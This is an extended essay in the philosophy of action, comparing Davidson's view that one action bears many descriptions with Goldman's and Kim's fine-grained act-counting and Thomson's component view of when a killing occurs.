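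Davidson traced his opponents' view to three connected mistakes. The first is to suppose that when I close a door of my own free will, some other action of mine causes me to close it. Normally no other action does, and nobody causes me to close it, not even myself. The second is to confuse the door's closing, which my hand movement does cause, with my closing of the door. Together these force the third mistake, which is to count moving my hand and closing the door as two actions, because nothing can cause itself and so one could cause the other only if they were distinct.

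Fink traces the causes to show the problem with counting two actions. When I open a door, moving my arm causes the door's opening. Suppose it also causes a second action, my opening the door, which causes the door's opening too. Then moving my arm causes the door's opening in two ways, directly and through the second action. Danto or Feinberg could reply that it does so only through the second action. But when I push a door and it swings, it is hard to find anything between the push and the swing that could be this second action.

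Many philosophers who count two actions here would agree with Davidson so far. Goldman, for example, holds that flipping a switch and turning on a light are different actions, but as *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) explains, he doesn't think the flipping causes the turning on. He thinks they are related in another way, which he calls generation. Refuting Danto and Feinberg is therefore not enough to show that there is only one action.

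### The queen and the poison

Davidson's argument for the identity concerns a queen who moves her hand so that a vial of poison empties into the king's ear. The king dies. We can set out the argument as follows, where "was" in the last four lines means "was the very same event as":

1. The queen's moving her hand did not cause her to kill the king.
2. Once she had moved her hand, nothing remained for her to do.
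3. Her moving her hand was her doing something that caused the king's death.
4. Her doing something that caused his death was her causing his death.
5. Her causing his death was her killing him.
6. Therefore, her moving her hand was her killing him.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 to 5 alone. Let *m* be her moving her hand, *d* her doing something that caused the death, *c* her causing the death, and *k* her killing the king. If *m* = *d*, *d* = *c* and *c* = *k*, then *m* = *k*. The first two premises are meant to rule out the idea that the killing was a further deed.

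Suppose that the queen, by moving her hand, did cause herself to kill the king. If we ask how she caused this, the only answer Davidson could imagine is that she did it by moving her hand. But that movement was already enough to kill the king, so a further act would have had no point. After the movement, Davidson wrote, "She has done her work; it only remains for the poison to do its." The queen also wanted to kill the king, that is, to do something that would cause his death, not to cause herself to kill him. We might say that she "brought herself" to do it, but this doesn't mean that one of her actions caused another.

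One might accept all this and still think that the killing is longer than the movement. Perhaps it begins when the hand moves and ends when the king dies. Davidson asked what would then join the movement and the death into one killing, and the answer must be that the movement caused the death. But in that case, in moving her hand, the queen was already doing something that caused the king's death. Davidson saw no difference between doing that and causing his death, or between causing his death and killing him. So the killing took no longer than the movement. (This has odd results for the date of the killing if the poison is slow.)

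A critic who accepts premise 5 must deny premise 3 or premise 4, depending on how we read the phrase "her doing something that caused his death". If the phrase refers to the thing she did, which caused the death, everyone can agree that this was her moving her hand. The critic can then reject premise 4 by denying that the thing she did was also her *causing* of the death, much as one might deny that a spark is the same thing as the spark's causing of a fire. If the phrase refers to the causing, premise 4 is trivial, and the critic will reject premise 3. On either reading, the disagreement is over whether an act that causes a death is the same event as the causing of that death.

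Davidson replies that his critics mistake a feature of a description for a feature of the event described. We can call a spark "the cause of the fire" without making the fire part of the spark. In the same way, we can describe the queen's movement by mentioning the king's death without making the death part of her action. This is right about descriptions in general, and it shows that "the queen killed the king" can be true even if she performed no action longer than a hand movement. It does not quite show that "the killing" refers to this short event rather than a longer one that includes the death. A critic could grant that the queen had nothing left to do and still hold that the killing wasn't over.

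The identity claim has another advantage, though. *Act individuation and basic acts* points out that everyone should agree that flipping the switch and turning on the light are very closely related. Davidson can say that the relation is identity, while anyone who counts two actions needs another account of it.

Premise 5 needs a restriction, because people can cause deaths without killing anyone. In one of Byrne's examples, A poisons B's gin. B notices, sets off to buy another bottle and is fatally hit by a car while crossing the road. A caused B's death but didn't kill B. The philosopher Judith Thomson made a similar point with a made-up verb. A school photographer tells his apprentice to "smile" the gloomy child in the back row. The apprentice knows that paying a more experienced apprentice to make the child smile wouldn't count as "smiling" the child, even though it would cause the child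 to smile.

Davidson allowed for such cases in a footnote, where he wrote that the argument goes through if we restrict the premise to cases where someone is killed "by doing something that causes his death". The queen's case meets this restriction, since nobody disputes that she killed the king by moving her hand. Byrne also argues that killing, breaking and melting don't reduce to causing. But Davidson's argument requires only that the queen's causing the death and her killing the king were the same event, not that killing reduces to causing in general. Still, he can't say without qualification that "each consequence presents us with a deed", as he did when he introduced the accordion effect.

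### One action, many descriptions

If the argument works, we can lengthen or shorten the description of an action while the action stays the same. We can begin with "the queen moved her hand" and add "thus causing the vial to empty into the king's ear", then "thus causing the poison to enter his body", and finally "thus causing the king to die". We can shorten the result to its first and last parts ("the queen moved her hand, thus causing the death of the king"), or to the last alone ("the queen killed the king"). We can also start with "the queen killed the king" and add "by pouring poison in his ear". Similarly, when a driver stops his car by pressing a pedal, we may hold him responsible for the car's stopping as well as for pressing the pedal, but we do so by pointing out what his action led to, without attributing a second action to him.

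People also say in court that one action was another. Pfeifer reports the trial of a man who had strangled a woman, at which a psychiatrist testified that in the man's mind the killing could have been an act of kindness. The prosecutor answered that "the kindness was the killing". In another case, discussed by the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, a New Jersey woman who had shot her boyfriend was sentenced to ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possession charges could be separate crimes, each deserving its own punishment, if they did not concern two actions. Davidson could answer that one action can break two laws, just as one event can satisfy two descriptions. Counting the woman's actions would not settle whether she should serve two sentences, which is a question about punishment.

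The claim that the two are one action is harder to reconcile with Davidson's own account of action sentences, which treats phrases like "with a knife" as conditions on an event. In *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, Pietroski considers John Wilkes Booth, who shot Lincoln with a pistol and pulled the trigger with his finger. If the shooting and the pulling were the same event, and "with a pistol" were a condition on that event, Booth would have pulled the trigger with a pistol. Pietroski proposes that Booth performed a single action although the shooting and the pulling are distinct events. This keeps Davidson's view that there is only one action, but gives up his assumption that the event reported by a verb like "shoot" is the action.

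### "We never do more than move our bodies"

Davidson concluded, "perhaps with a shock of surprise", that our basic actions are all the actions there are. Since he also held that basic actions are bodily movements, he added, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

As Fink notes, Davidson reached this conclusion by combining the claim that all our actions are basic with the claim that all basic actions are movements of the body. The argument about the queen supports only the first claim. The second depends on a broad idea of bodily movement, which has to include standing still and perhaps even deciding and doing sums. One can reject the second claim and still agree that the queen performed one action.

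Davidson was not denying that people build dams or commit murders when he wrote the sentence about moving our bodies, though it sounds that way. In a note added in 1979, he said that the sentence is not false but is misleading out of context. "If I move the earth, this sounds like more than moving my body," he wrote, and he thought his argument showed that it is not more. Someone who moves earth with a shovel does move earth, and her doing so is the same action as her moving her arms.

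The claim that all actions are basic is also puzzling. A basic action is one we don't do by doing something else, but the queen killed the king by moving her hand, so her killing him seems not to be basic. Hornsby, in *Action and aberration*, finds the same kind of puzzle in the work of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who identifies complex actions with basic acts while assuming that basic acts are not complex.

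Davidson's solution was to treat "basic" in the same way as "intentional". Oedipus's blow was intentional only under some descriptions. Likewise, the queen's single action was basic when described as moving her hand, but not when described as killing the king. If being basic belonged to the event itself, as its date and place do, the same event would have to be both basic and not basic. So basic actions, like intentional actions, are not a class of events. Davidson admits that "all actions are basic" is a perhaps misleading way of saying that every action is basic under some description.

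This also affects the meaning of "by". Since "she killed him by moving her hand" describes only one action, "by" must concern how two descriptions of that action are connected, not how two actions are related. Her action can be described as killing the king because moving her hand caused his death.

Davidson thought the argument's main benefit was that it simplified the problem of agency. He had hoped to explain what it is to be the agent of a basic action and then extend the explanation to other actions. He concluded that there are no other actions, "only further descriptions" of the basic ones. The queen is related to the killing in the same way she is related to the movement of her hand, so we need to explain only one relation. Davidson had still not explained that relation without mentioning intention.

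### Preparation, knowledge and trying

Davidson admitted that his conclusion may seem to share some drawbacks of the older doctrine that all we ever do is will things to happen. He replied to three objections.

The first is that many actions need preparation. Before I can hit a bull's eye, I must load my gun, raise it, aim and pull the trigger, so hitting the bull's eye can hardly be basic. Davidson agreed that we often have to perform some actions to prepare for another. But once the gun is loaded and in my hands, I can hit the bull's eye just by holding my arms in a certain position and moving my trigger finger. Loading the gun was an earlier action that made it possible for that movement to be an act of hitting the bull's eye. Similarly, the queen had to get the poison beforehand, but getting it was not part of moving her hand.

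This reply works because the agent has to make only one movement. But Feinberg's complex acts include rescuing a drowning swimmer, which takes a series of acts with a common purpose, and no single movement of the arms or legs is the rescue. Davidson could say that the rescue is the whole series of movements, described by its outcome. That seems a natural extension of his view, but he would then have to allow that one action can have other actions as parts, which he didn't discuss in "Agency".

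According to the second objection, I know without observation that I am performing a basic action, but I have to look at the target to find out whether I have hit the bull's eye. Davidson again appeals to descriptions. Like the man making carbon copies, I may know what I am doing under one description but not another. I know that I am moving my finger but may not know that I am hitting the bull's eye, even if these are the same action.

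The last objection is that basic actions are supposed to be things we just do, while we have to try to hit a bull's eye, and often fail. Davidson answered that an attempt at one thing may just be something else that I do. When I try to turn on a light, for example, I flick a switch, which I normally don't have to try to do. If the switch is stiff, I may have to try to flick it, and that attempt consists of something else I can do without trying, such as moving my hand. An action is an attempt only under some of its descriptions, so the need to try gives us no reason to count a second action.

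The reply requires that the person do something without trying. Usually he does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone whose fingers have suddenly become paralyzed. If he doesn't know this, he may try to move a finger and fail. He seems to have tried, but he made no bodily movement that could be identical to his trying.

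## The view that each thing done is a separate action

When a man flips a switch, turns on a light and alerts a prowler, Davidson counts one action, while the American philosopher Alvin Goldman counted at least three. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Goldman treated each thing the man does as a separate action and worked out how such actions fit together. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended a similar view of events in general. Most of the arguments for this fine-grained view use the principle that if *a* and *b* are the same thing, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. Goldman therefore looked for things that are true of the flipping but false of the alerting.

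### Actions as exemplified properties

Goldman treated mowing a lawn or buying a Jaguar as a property that John can have, just as he can have the property of being six feet tall. In the terms Pfeifer quotes from him, mowing one's lawn is an act-type, a property that is true of many people at many times. John's exemplifying that property on one occasion is an act-token, Goldman's term for a particular action. Act-tokens are identical if and only if they involve the same agent, property and time.

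Kim wrote an event as [x, P, t], where x is an object, P a property and t a time. The event exists if and only if x has P at t, and the condition for identity is:

[x, P, t] = [y, Q, u] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = u.

Suppose John's flipping the switch is [John, flipping the switch, midnight] and his alerting the prowler is [John, alerting the prowler, midnight]. The person and the time are the same, but the properties differ, because people often flip switches without alerting anybody. These are therefore two events under Kim's condition.

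P is the event's "constitutive" property. According to *Events processes and properties* (2024), this property alone makes the event the one it is, although the event can have many others. For example, John's flipping the switch can also be noisy and unwise. Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), compares an action to the whiteness of a particular sheet of paper. Many things are white, but the whiteness of this sheet is a particular that couldn't exist without the sheet. Philosophers call such particulars tropes. Goldman adds that each trope is an instance of exactly one property, so the redness of a sheet is an instance of being red but not of being colored.

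The number of actions depends on this last claim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with Kim that events are tropes, but denied in *Précis of Events and their Names* that Kim's way of counting them follows. A single trope might be an instance of several properties, so one event could be both a flipping of a switch and an alerting of a prowler. Goldman admits that this position is intelligible, so he needs separate arguments to show that the flipping and the alerting are two events.

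### Generation

If these acts are not identical, something else must explain why they belong together. Goldman explained this with a relation he called generation, which he thought we express with the word "by". No act generates itself, and if A generates B, then B doesn't generate A. If A generates B and B generates C, then A generates C. The agent doesn't do the generated act afterwards. We can't say, for example, that the man flipped the switch and later turned on the light. Pfeifer sets out the four kinds of generation that Goldman distinguished.

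In causal generation, the first act has an effect, and the second act is the agent's causing that effect. Flipping the switch makes the light go on, so it generates the act of turning on the light. Closing a door may generate the act of preventing a fly from coming in.

Conventional generation depends on a rule. For example, a driver who puts his arm out of the window signals a turn because there is a rule that this counts as signalling.

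Simple generation requires only the right circumstances, not a rule or a further effect. If George has just jumped six feet, my jumping six feet three inches generates my outjumping George. The circumstances can include a state of mind, so dangling a line in the water generates fishing if the person hopes to catch fish.

In augmentation generation, the further act is the original act plus some detail about how the agent performs it. For example, running a mile generates running a mile at eight miles an hour.

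Goldman drew these relations as trees, with a basic act at the root. In the case of the prowler, suppose that the click of the switch also wakes the dog:

```
  alerting the prowler
           |
  lighting up the room
           |
  turning on the light       waking the dog
               \               /
              flipping the switch
                       |
              moving his finger
```

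Each line here stands for causal generation, and the man does what is at the top of a line by doing what is at the bottom. The tree branches because he neither alerts the prowler by waking the dog nor wakes the dog by alerting the prowler. Davidson would count the whole tree as one action. Goldman counts six, and augmentation would add more, such as flipping the switch quickly.

### "By" runs in one direction

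John alerts a burglar by turning on a floodlight. He doesn't turn on the floodlight by alerting the burglar. Identity, on the other hand, runs both ways. Goldman turns this into an argument:

1. John alerted the burglar by turning on the floodlight.
2. Suppose that his alerting the burglar was his moving his finger.
3. Then he moved his finger by turning on the floodlight.

The conclusion is absurd, so Goldman rejects the supposition.

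Davidson can reply that "by" connects descriptions of an action. The step from 1 to 3 would then be as faulty as the step from "Oedipus intentionally struck the stranger" to "Oedipus intentionally struck his father". Goldman finds little evidence that "by" works like this. But the philosopher Carl Ginet gave the example of a pianist who plays a C-major chord by playing C, E and G together. Playing the chord seems to be the same act as playing the three notes, yet she doesn't play the notes by playing the chord. Goldman suspects that there are two acts even here, related as some philosophers think a statue is related to its marble. His view is possible, but Ginet's example will persuade most people who don't already hold it.

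Norvin Richards, another defender of Davidson, compared the case to Gerald Ford, who was the most powerful American in virtue of being president but was not president in virtue of being the most powerful American. It does not follow that the president and the most powerful American were two men. Goldman answers that Ford's *being president* and his *being the most powerful American* are two states of affairs, and that acts correspond to these. His answer assumes that an act is more like Ford's being president than like Ford, which Davidson denies.

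These replies don't explain why we can't reverse a "by" sentence. *By*, a defense of Anscombe's view that draws on linguistics, offers an explanation. In "The *Chesapeake* signalled surrender by lowering the flag", the words "signalled surrender" don't describe an event on their own. They have a gap that "lowering the flag" fills. The sentence therefore gives two descriptions of one event, "lowered the flag" and "signalled surrender by lowering the flag". We can't reverse it because "lowered the flag" has no such gap. This account keeps the single event but creates a problem for Davidson. If "killed the king" doesn't describe an event on its own either, he can't simply say that the queen's killing the king was her moving her hand.

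Pfeifer questions whether "by" always runs in one direction. He suggests that a driver might signal for a turn by raising his arm and also raise his arm by signalling for a turn, perhaps because he needs an innocent-looking way to raise it. But Goldman's argument needs only one case in which the reversed sentence is false, and the floodlight seems to be one.

### Causes and effects

John pulled a trigger, the gun fired, and the bullet killed Jim. John's pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that his killing Jim caused the gun to fire. If the killing didn't cause the gun to fire, the pulling and the killing have different effects and can't be the same action.

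Anscombe thought this was the only argument of Goldman's that was "not merely frivolous". She replied to it in "Under a Description" (1979), an essay in her collection *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*. It also sounds odd to say that a man married his widow, though he did marry the woman who became his widow, because that description wasn't yet true of her. In the same way, "killing Jim" came to be true of John's act only because the gun went off and Jim died. It no longer sounds odd if we say that John's act, which turned out to be the killing of Jim, caused the gun to go off.

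The order of events matters less in another of Goldman's examples. Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Goldman denies that Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, because Dolly's falling asleep had no effect on Molly. But a paraphrase like Anscombe's works here too, since it is natural to say that what put Dolly to sleep woke Molly. Goldman could answer that the playing put Dolly to sleep, and that Ned's putting her to sleep was a further act. The disagreement is then the same as the one about the queen, over whether an act that causes something is the same event as the agent's causing it. The piano example can't settle that disagreement, because how we judge the example depends on which side we take.

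Goldman's argument from the causes of actions is stronger. John has been quarrelling with his wife, and when the telephone rings he says "hello" very loudly. His tension from the quarrel helped cause him to say it loudly, but it didn't cause him to say "hello", which he would have done anyway. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a similar example about a car moving at 63 miles an hour. The driver's tug on the steering wheel makes the car move in a certain direction, but the driver's foot on the pedal determines its speed. Goldman concludes that saying "hello" and saying it loudly are two acts, and that the car's moving in that direction and its moving at that speed are two events.

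Davidson had considered such sentences in "Causal Relations" (1967), which appears in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Someone may say that a collapse was caused not by the fact that a bolt gave way but by the fact that it gave way so suddenly. Davidson proposed that "caused" here means "causally explains", and that explanations relate statements rather than events. By this reasoning, there was only one greeting, and John's tension explains why it was loud but not why he greeted the caller.

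A defender of the identity view might instead say that the loudness is an aspect of the greeting with its own causes. Goldman points out that such aspects would be tropes, so this would bring back the fine-grained entities under another name. Davidson avoids this by treating statements as the things that get separate causal explanations. Whether that is enough depends on whether John's tension acted on the loudness in particular or we only explain what happened that way. This is a substantive disagreement about causation, and it also arises for events that aren't actions.

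Anscombe had another answer. Suppose there is an international crisis because the president of France, Charles de Gaulle, made a speech. It seems false that there is a crisis because the man with the biggest nose in France made a speech, even if de Gaulle is that man. Anscombe accepted that causal statements are intensional, so replacing one description of an act with another description of the same act can make a true causal statement false. Davidson could not accept this, because he held that causation relates events however we describe them.

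### Why Brutus stabbed and why he killed

Kim also argued that explaining why Brutus killed Caesar is not the same as explaining why he stabbed him, so the killing and the stabbing seem to be different events. Davidson answered that explanations, too, depend on how we describe what we are explaining. An explanation of why Walter Scott died need not explain why the author of *Waverley* died, but Scott was the author of *Waverley*, and even Kim didn't think there were two deaths.

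Davidson agreed that Brutus had different reasons for stabbing Caesar and for killing him. Brutus presumably reasoned that stabbing Caesar would be a good way of killing him. But, like the queen, he had nothing further to do after the stabbing. Davidson thought people resist the claim that the stabbing was the killing because many stabbings aren't killings, and this one might not have been. But it did result in Caesar's death, so it was a killing, just as Scott was the author of *Waverley*, though he might never have written it.

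Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, makes this reply easier to accept by distinguishing actions from things people do. Anna's writing of the word "blue" at noon is an event, which can't happen again. What Anna *does* is write the word "blue", and she can do that again tomorrow, as can anyone else. If Mary flips a switch and turns on a light, she does two things, but her doing one is the same event as her doing the other. The answer to "Why did she do that?" depends on which thing we mean. Mary moved her finger because she thought this would flip the switch, and turned on the light because she wanted to read.

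This explains, without positing extra events, why it is natural to say the man with the prowler did several things. Goldman's act-types are close to Hornsby's things done, and everyone can agree that there were several of those. But unlike Hornsby, Goldman holds that there was also a separate event for each.

### Adverbs

Adverbs are a problem for Davidson because he treated most of them as descriptions of events. If Booth's shooting Lincoln was the same event as his pulling the trigger, then he must have pulled the trigger with a pistol and shot Lincoln with his finger.

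One reply compares these phrases to "big" and "small". A single creature can be both a big ant and a small animal. Likewise, a single event might be "with a pistol" *for a shooting* but not *for a pulling*. Pietroski finds this strained in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, and he seems right. "Big" means big compared with other things of the same kind, while "with a pistol" doesn't compare Booth's act with anything.

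The linguist Terence Parsons drew an even stranger consequence. Suppose I alert a burglar by turning on a light, and my turning on the light and my alerting the burglar are one event. Then that event is a turning on and an alerting, and it is of the light and of the burglar. If these are separate conditions, we can recombine them and infer that I turned on the burglar and alerted the light.

Davidson replied in "Adverbs of Action" (1985) by changing his analysis. He now treated "I alerted the burglar" as reporting two events but only one action:

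∃e ∃f [Agent(I, e) & Alerting(f, the burglar) & Caused(e, f)]

In English, there are two events, and I was the agent of the first. The first event, my turning on the light, caused the second, the burglar's becoming alert. Davidson took "turn on" always to require both someone who turns something on and a thing turned on. He didn't treat these as separate conditions, so we can't infer that I turned on the burglar.

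The analysis also explains how an action can seem both quick and slow. Davidson imagined arming a large catapult by turning a crank, which stresses a wooden arm through gears and levers. He turns the crank rapidly, but the catapult arms slowly. His turning the crank is the same action as his arming the catapult, and that action is quick. Only its effect, the catapult's becoming armed, is slow. Similarly, if one shot at pool sends the eight-ball into the corner pocket and the seven-ball into the side pocket, "into the corner pocket" and "into the side pocket" describe the movements of the balls, not the player's single action.

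The same treatment might work for Booth's case. "With a pistol" would describe Lincoln's being shot, while "with his finger" would describe the pulling of the trigger that caused it. But Davidson would then need a rule for deciding which event a phrase describes. Without one, "with his finger" could also describe Booth's movement in "Booth shot Lincoln with his finger", which would make that sentence true.

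The analysis is less useful when the further act has no further effect. Goldman imagines a secret agent who identifies himself by saying that he has come to pick up the garbage. He says this openly but signals secretly, and he may say it clumsily although the signal isn't clumsy. The remark counts as a signal by convention, so there may be no second event for "secretly" to describe. Davidson has two plausible replies, although Goldman sees no prospect of a satisfactory one. "Secretly" concerns what other people know, and they can know that an act is a remark without knowing that it is a signal. "Clumsily" may depend on how the act is described, as "big" depends on how a thing is described, since a clumsy remark can be a skilful signal.

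But these answers don't cover every case. Pietroski mentions an example from David Wiggins, in which someone signals that the coast is clear by walking uphill. The walking is uphill but the signalling is not, and "uphill" is not a comparison and doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

Anscombe, who also believed in a single action, thought such cases refuted Davidson's account of adverbs. In her example, a man buys something from B with cash and thereby bribes B's brother C, who is a judge, but he does not bribe C with cash. Anscombe concluded that we can detach phrases about time and place from their verbs but usually not other phrases. This protects the identity view, but it gives up Davidson's explanation of why "He bribed C with cash" entails "He bribed C". Adverbs are therefore a more serious problem for Davidson's account of action sentences than for his claim that there is one action.

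### Davidson's criterion for identical events

An agreed test for the identity of events would help to settle the matter. Davidson meant his 1969 test by causes and effects to do better than sameness of time and place, since a metal ball might grow warmer while rotating through 35 degrees, and these seem to be two changes. For any events x and y, the test was:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, z caused x if and only if z caused y, and x caused z if and only if y caused z.

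Davidson thought this would be especially useful for deciding whether a pain was identical with some event in the body. The best evidence that they were identical would be evidence that they had the same causes and effects. He recognized that the proposal might look circular, but pointed out that the right-hand side doesn't mention identity.

The criterion can't settle the dispute between Davidson and Goldman, even apart from Quine's objection that it is circular. If John's killing Jim didn't cause the gun to fire, then by the criterion the killing and his pulling the trigger are two events. If the killing did cause the gun to fire, the criterion gives no reason to count them as two. As Anscombe observed, Davidson will say that John's speaking and his speaking loudly have the same causes and effects, and Goldman will deny it.

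In his 1985 reply to Quine, Davidson abandoned the criterion and accepted Quine's alternative, that events are identical if they occupy the same places at the same times. By this test, the ball's warming and its rotation are one event. Davidson now thought his earlier worry about such cases "perhaps overdone". But Goldman has no more reason to accept this test than the old one, since he allows different acts to happen at the same time and place. It is also questionable whether a killing occupies the same time as the movement that causes the death.

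Anscombe denied that we need a general criterion of identity. If I say that there is a child magician, I mean that someone is a child and the same person is a magician, and nobody asks me for such a criterion. Likewise, if a man moved his fist once and struck one blow, and his movement was a blow, then "the movement" and "the blow" describe the same event. To avoid this conclusion, Goldman must deny that the movement of the fist was, strictly speaking, a blow. This denial is a considerable drawback of his view, although his claim that each trope is an instance of only one property seems to require it.

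### How much of the dispute is verbal

The most common complaint against the fine-grained view is that it yields too many events. *What Events Are* gives the example of a sparrow that falls to the ground. Bennett objects that, on Kim's view, the sparrow suffered many falls, some irregular and others not. The legal philosopher Michael Moore raised a similar problem. If John kisses Mary once, tenderly, on the cheek, it seems absurd that several events took place.

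Goldman replies that there was only one kissing, because John's kissing Mary was the only instance of that act-type. His kissing her tenderly was an instance of a different type, so it doesn't count as a second kissing. This avoids the miscount but requires some fine distinctions. On his view, "John's tender kissing of Mary" names the plain kissing, while "John's kissing of Mary tenderly" names another act. Moore also objected that the view makes even the laziest of us very busy. Goldman has a better answer to this, since how busy we are depends on our effort and attention, not on how many acts we perform.

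Some philosophers have tried to reduce the number of events without adopting the identity view. Gozzano (2015), in *Kim on events*, takes adverbs to modify events rather than the properties that constitute them, so if someone kisses tenderly, the kissing and the tender kissing are one event. In *Actions and Events* (1975), Beardsley proposed that causal generation gives distinct actions but the other three kinds of generation do not. On his view, flipping a switch and turning on a light are two actions, while saying "hello" and saying it loudly are one. These positions fit our ordinary ways of counting better than Goldman's does. They don't vindicate Davidson's view, because Beardsley still counts flipping the switch and turning on the light as separate actions.

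Anscombe suspected that Kim was engaged in "another enterprise" and that she and Kim did not really disagree. Suppose two people bet on a throw of two dice, one on getting a six and a five, the other on getting a six on die A and a five on die B. If both win, two events have occurred in the language of probability, but there was only one throw. Anscombe had no objection to calling these two events, as long as we can also say that they occurred together in a single happening. Similarly, a chess player who mates by moving his queen has made only one move. Anscombe couldn't see the point of adding that he performed two acts, if each of the acts was a move.

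Goldman can also translate between the two ways of counting. He says that what Davidson calls a single act is either the basic act at the root of a tree or the whole tree. He needs this translation for the law. Someone who throws one punch may commit both battery and aggravated battery, and courts don't want to punish him for both. Goldman counts these as two acts, so he has to restate the rule against double punishment as one about offenses that come from the same basic act. The identity view has the opposite difficulty when Smith kills Jones and Long with a single shot. Smith has done more wrong than if he had killed only Jones, so he seems to have committed two killings. Moore counts only one act, so he has to say that killing Jones and killing Long are two types of wrong that a single act can belong to.

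Much of the disagreement about how many actions there were is therefore verbal. Both sides can describe the finger's movement, its effects and everything the man did, and each can restate the other's count. The disagreement about causation is substantive, since Goldman thinks that causes can produce the loudness of a greeting without producing the greeting, and Davidson does not. Which of them is right matters less for the problem of agency, because Goldman's trees also begin with a basic act, such as moving a finger, and he too must explain what makes that act something the man did.

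## The view that an action includes its effects, and the time of a killing

If the queen's killing the king was the same action as her moving her hand, the killing was over as soon as her hand stopped, however slowly the poison worked. Davidson raised this problem for his own view in "The Individuation of Events" (1969). A man who wants to kill a space traveller pours poison into the water tank of a spaceship while it is on Earth. When the traveller reaches Mars, he drinks the water and dies. If the man pours the poison in March and the traveller dies in October, when did the man kill him?

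Davidson thought no principle about events more certain than that identical events take up the same time. Together with his view that the killing was the pouring, this has an uncomfortable result:

1. The man's killing the traveller was his pouring the poison.
2. Identical events take up the same time.
3. The pouring was over in March.
4. So the killing was over in March.
5. So by April the man had killed the traveller, who was alive and on his way to Mars.

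Goldman used delays like this to argue that the killing is a separate act from the shooting. In Pfeifer's version of the argument, Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. The shooting took place twelve hours before the death, but it sounds false to say that the killing did, so they must be two events. It isn't clear that Goldman can use this argument, though, because according to Pfeifer he also held that an act and any act it generates are done during the same time. If so, the killing was also done around noon, twelve hours before the death.

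### A killing that lasts until the death

Judith Thomson gave a simpler answer in "The Time of a Killing" (1971) and in her book *Acts and Other Events* (1977). Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet defended similar views. On this component view, a killing is a large event with smaller events as parts. The killing of the traveller begins with the pouring, continues while the poisoned water travels to Mars, and ends when he dies. The pouring is only the first part of the killing, so the two aren't identical and the argument above fails at its first step.

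Thomson held that any true answer to the question of when one person killed another must give a period that includes both the act and the death. The man poisoned the water in March and the traveller died in October, so by this rule "in March" and "in October" are both false, but "between March and October" is true. This fits the way people talk. If someone asked when the man killed the traveller, most of us would be unhappy with either month alone and would explain what happened in each. Similarly, if a doctor injects a slow-acting drug on Monday and the patient recovers on Thursday, it is hard to name the day on which she cured him.

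The component view also explains why "by" works in only one direction. The man killed the traveller by pouring the poison because the pouring was the part of the killing he did himself, and it caused the rest. He didn't pour the poison by killing the traveller, since the killing isn't part of the pouring. Goldman's floodlight argument therefore gives us no reason to accept a separate act for every property. A component theorist can count saying "hello" and saying it loudly as one act, because they have the same parts. The same goes for Ginet's pianist, who plays a chord by playing three notes, because the chord isn't a further effect of the notes. On this view, there are more actions than Davidson counts and fewer than Goldman counts.

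In *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, Pietroski uses a version of the view to solve the problem about Booth's pistol. He proposes that words like "shooting" apply to complex events that have actions and their effects as parts. Booth's shooting of Lincoln was a larger event than his pulling of the trigger, so the shooting can have been done with a pistol even though the pulling was not.

The philosopher Lawrence Davis, whom Pfeifer quotes, proposed a way to decide which effects an action includes. If a description of an act entails that the agent brought about some event, the act includes that event and whatever links the two. "He killed the traveller" entails that there was a death, so the killing includes the death but not the funeral. If the man thereby bankrupted the traveller's employer, that was a longer action, which ended with the bankruptcy. On this view, Austin's remark about smaller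 and larger stretches of events can be taken literally. A longer description may refer to a longer action that contains the shorter one, though no single action changes length.

Pfeifer objects that nobody would accept such a principle for things other than events. "Married man" entails that there is a spouse, but a married man doesn't have his spouse as a part. Davidson made the same point about the spark we describe as the cause of a fire. So we can't infer the parts of a killing from the meaning of "kill" without further argument. To supply one, the component theorist argues that including the death gives the killing the right date.

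### The agent who has finished, or died

Davidson's main objection, which he also made about the queen, is that the man has nothing left to do once the poison is in the tank. Component theorists can accept this, since they count the poison's effects as part of the killing.

The objection is harder to answer if a truck hits and kills the man in April. On the component view, the killing goes on until October, so the man seems to spend six months killing someone while he is dead. Philosophers call this the problem of the acting dead.

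A component theorist can reply that an event may continue after one of the people involved has stopped taking part. A war doesn't end just because the general who started it dies in the first week. Davidson himself wrote, in an essay on recurring events, that an event's parts may be separated in time, as in a chess tournament. So he can't object to an event made up of the pouring, the poison's journey and the death. But we don't normally call the whole war the general's *action*, and component theorists have to explain why the whole killing is the poisoner's action when most of it happens without him.

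Defenders of the component view can't simply use the test from "Agency", on which an event is someone's action if it is intentional under some description. The killing passes the test because the man intentionally killed the traveller. But the man who flicks a switch also alerts a prowler without meaning to. On the component view, his alerting the prowler is a long event that ends with the prowler's alarm. He flicked the switch intentionally, but that was only an early part of the event, and nothing he did intentionally seems to be the whole of it. The test needs an extra clause, which might say that an event is also an action if it begins with an intentional action that causes the rest. This repair is reasonable, but it makes each longer action depend on the shorter one that begins it, and Davidson would say that the shorter one is the only action.

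The component view also has difficulties with causes. Pfeifer imagines a forensic investigator who points to a bruise on a corpse and says that homicide definitely caused this death. If the homicide includes the death, then the death is part of its own cause. The component theorist could answer that the investigator means the act with which the homicide began. Anscombe defended the identity view in a similar way, by paraphrasing awkward sentences about killings.

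Both sides need such paraphrases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the claim that Anscombe's man at the pump moved his hands before he poisoned the inhabitants. This is an objection to Davidson and Anscombe, because if moving his hands *was* poisoning the inhabitants, he seems to have moved his hands before he moved his hands. But the claim isn't quite true on the component view either. If the movement is part of the poisoning, it ended before the poisoning did but did not come before the whole of it.

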